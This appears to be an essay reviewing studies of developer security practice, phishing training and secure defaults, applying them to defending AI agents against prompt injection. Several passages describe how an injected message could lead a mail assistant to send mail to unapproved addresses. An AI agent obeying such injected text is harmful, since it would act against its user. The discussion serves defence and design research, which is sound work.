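Telling people to use AI did not make their passwords safer, but asking them for security still made a large difference. In an earlier lab session, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and adopted all of its suggestions except its recommendation of a good hashing library.

The freelancers greatly overestimated how likely they were to provide security without being asked. Of the 40 who had been asked for it, 31 said they would have provided it anyway, but only six of the 40 who hadn't been asked did so. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the first group would probably have behaved much like the second without the request. Surveys that ask practitioners whether they build secure software may be wrong by a similar margin.

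The AI tools in this study are now old. A current coding agent may hash passwords without being asked, so the developer could get a secure result without thinking about security.

### Would asking help against prompt injection?

The best reason to think so is that many of these developers could have done the work but didn't think anyone wanted it. Builders of agents face similar pressure to deliver features. If the client for Maria's mail assistant specified in writing that the assistant must never send mail to an unapproved address after reading a stranger's message, the developer would have a requirement to meet and the client could test it. Researchers have already published designs that limit what an injected prompt can do, so the developer wouldn't have to invent one.

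The strongest reason to doubt that these findings apply to prompt injection is that it has no complete fix, while password storage has a known solution. Even so, eight of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security first submitted insecure code, although the right answer was easy to find online. A developer asked to "make the assistant secure against prompt injection" might add a stern system prompt or a filter and be as confident in it as the freelancer was in MD5. Securing an assistant can also remove features people use. Users don't notice when a site hashes their passwords, but Maria will notice if her assistant can no longer reply to strangers.

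A general request for security will therefore probably make developers try harder, but there is little assurance that they will choose the right defence. A request that names the forbidden action is more likely to produce that defence. Researchers could test this by hiring freelancers to build a small mail assistant, giving each freelancer no security request, a general one or a specific one, and then attacking the finished assistants.

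The timing of a request for security may also matter more for agents. In the 2024 experiment, asking for security after the first submission raised the average score of the group with no instructions from 1.3 to 5.2. Hashing is easy to add to a finished registration page, but a client who has seen an assistant's sending tool work is likely to object to its removal.

### What the workplace adds

Developers at a company also depend on its priorities and on the time and support it gives them. Ryan and colleagues surveyed programmers around the world until January 2022 and analysed 962 responses. To measure practice, they asked about 12 security activities, such as using automated code checkers and hiring outside testers. Charles Weir and colleagues had identified these 12 as the most common in data from a long-running study of more than 100 organisations.

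The number of activities had a correlation of 0.63 with a supportive environment, meaning one with time for security, good communication about it and a sense that it is a priority. The correlation was 0.31 with developers' own security knowledge and 0.20 with their interest in security, so the workplace may matter more than what an individual knows. But each respondent rated everything, and a company that already does a lot for security may give its staff the impression that security is a priority. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and the password experiments give good reason to distrust such ratings.

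The survey also found that more than half of those affected by a breach improved their practices in the long term, while about a quarter of individuals and teams didn't improve them. The rest made changes but abandoned them within a few months. If researchers run workshops with development teams and count their practices before and after, a count taken in the final week would include improvements that teams are about to abandon. Researchers would also need to compare similar teams that had no workshop to tell how many would have improved anyway.

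Support from management should also help with prompt injection, because a team needs time and authority to redesign an agent whether or not a complete fix exists. The list of 12 activities is less likely to help, because several involve finding, recording and tracking bugs, which suits flaws that a team can fully repair. A team could do all 12 and still release an assistant that reads email from strangers and can send messages to anyone. A count for teams that build agents would need different items, such as whether someone reviews the tools an agent can use while it reads outside text.

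### Phishing training at a hospital system

The largest experiment described here involved ordinary staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email immediately saw training material, while in the fifth they saw only an error page.

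Employees in the training groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the others, with rates across the ten emails of about 12.0% and 13.8%. If ten people receive such an email and decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one of them clicks from about 77% to 72%. Click rates varied far more from one email to another. In the untrained group, fewer than 2% clicked on an email about an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

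One reason is that few people took in the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but didn't finish. The lesson may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons.

Other results vary. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. Ho and colleagues report that in a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit, a 52% fall in susceptibility within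 six to eight months, but a few test emails that were easier to spot in the later months could produce such a fall without any learning.

Teaching developers about prompt injection could still be useful despite the results of the hospital trial. Hospital staff have to make the right decision about every email, often in seconds and while thinking about something else. A developer can spend a day deciding which tools an agent needs, look up a design, test it and ask a colleague. One good decision then protects every user. The training also differs, since a course for developers can last hours and include practice on code.

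The trial is more relevant to people who approve an agent's actions, because they too face a long series of mostly harmless requests. The best argument against applying its result to them is that software can add facts to a permission request, whereas the attacker writes the whole phishing email. Even so, a short lesson on prompt injection would probably do little for someone who approves a hundred requests a day.

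### Safer defaults and programming interfaces

Ho and colleagues suggest that spending on technical measures may do more good than spending on training. One of their examples is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website, so it can protect people who haven't noticed that a site is fake.

The password experiments contain similar examples for developers. The bcrypt library adds a random salt automatically, so every freelancer who used it got one. Of 17 who used other kinds of hashing that did not require a salt, only three added one, and only one of those salts was random. In Yardim and colleagues' student sessions, one participant salted the passwords correctly by copying an example that used bcrypt, but didn't know what salting was when interviewed.

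Warnings can also help. *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory* (Ryan, Stol and Roedig, 2023) describes an experiment in which 53 developers used either an ordinary encryption library or one that displayed security advice when they made a mistake. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of those who received a warning improved their insecure code.

A safe option that developers have to switch on is much less effective. Half of the 40 students used Spring, a programming framework with built-in support for storing passwords. Among the students who used some security, all but one of the Spring group scored 6 out of 7, while scores in the other group ranged from 2 to 6. But no student used Spring's support unless asked for security. Safe tools also have to be easy to install. Two students who had trouble adding bcrypt to their project asked ChatGPT for something that needed no extra library,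 and both ended up with weaker protection.

The argument for using secure defaults against prompt injection is that they protect users even when the developer has never heard of the attack. Toolkits for building agents could require a login, give tools read-only access and ask for approval before sending anything, unless the developer changes these settings. The examples in their documentation matter too, because every student who stored passwords securely had copied code. Padilla blames quick-start setup for open MCP servers, but it could spread a safe configuration just as easily.

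The counterargument is that bcrypt suits almost any website, whereas the right permissions for an agent depend on its job. A mail assistant that can't send mail is safe but may be useless to Maria. Developers will also change defaults that get in their way, as many Claude Code users have done with permission checks.

Defaults should therefore carry over well for logins and access to files, where one setting suits most projects, and less well for the choice of tools. For tools, an interface could require developers to decide instead of supplying a default. PBKDF2, another password-hashing method, won't run until the developer supplies a salt. An agent toolkit could require developers to state which tools read outside text and which can send or delete things, and block combining the two kinds until someone explicitly allows it. Some developers would find a way around this. One freelancer met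 PBKDF2's requirement by giving every password the same salt, and a developer in a hurry could label every tool harmless.
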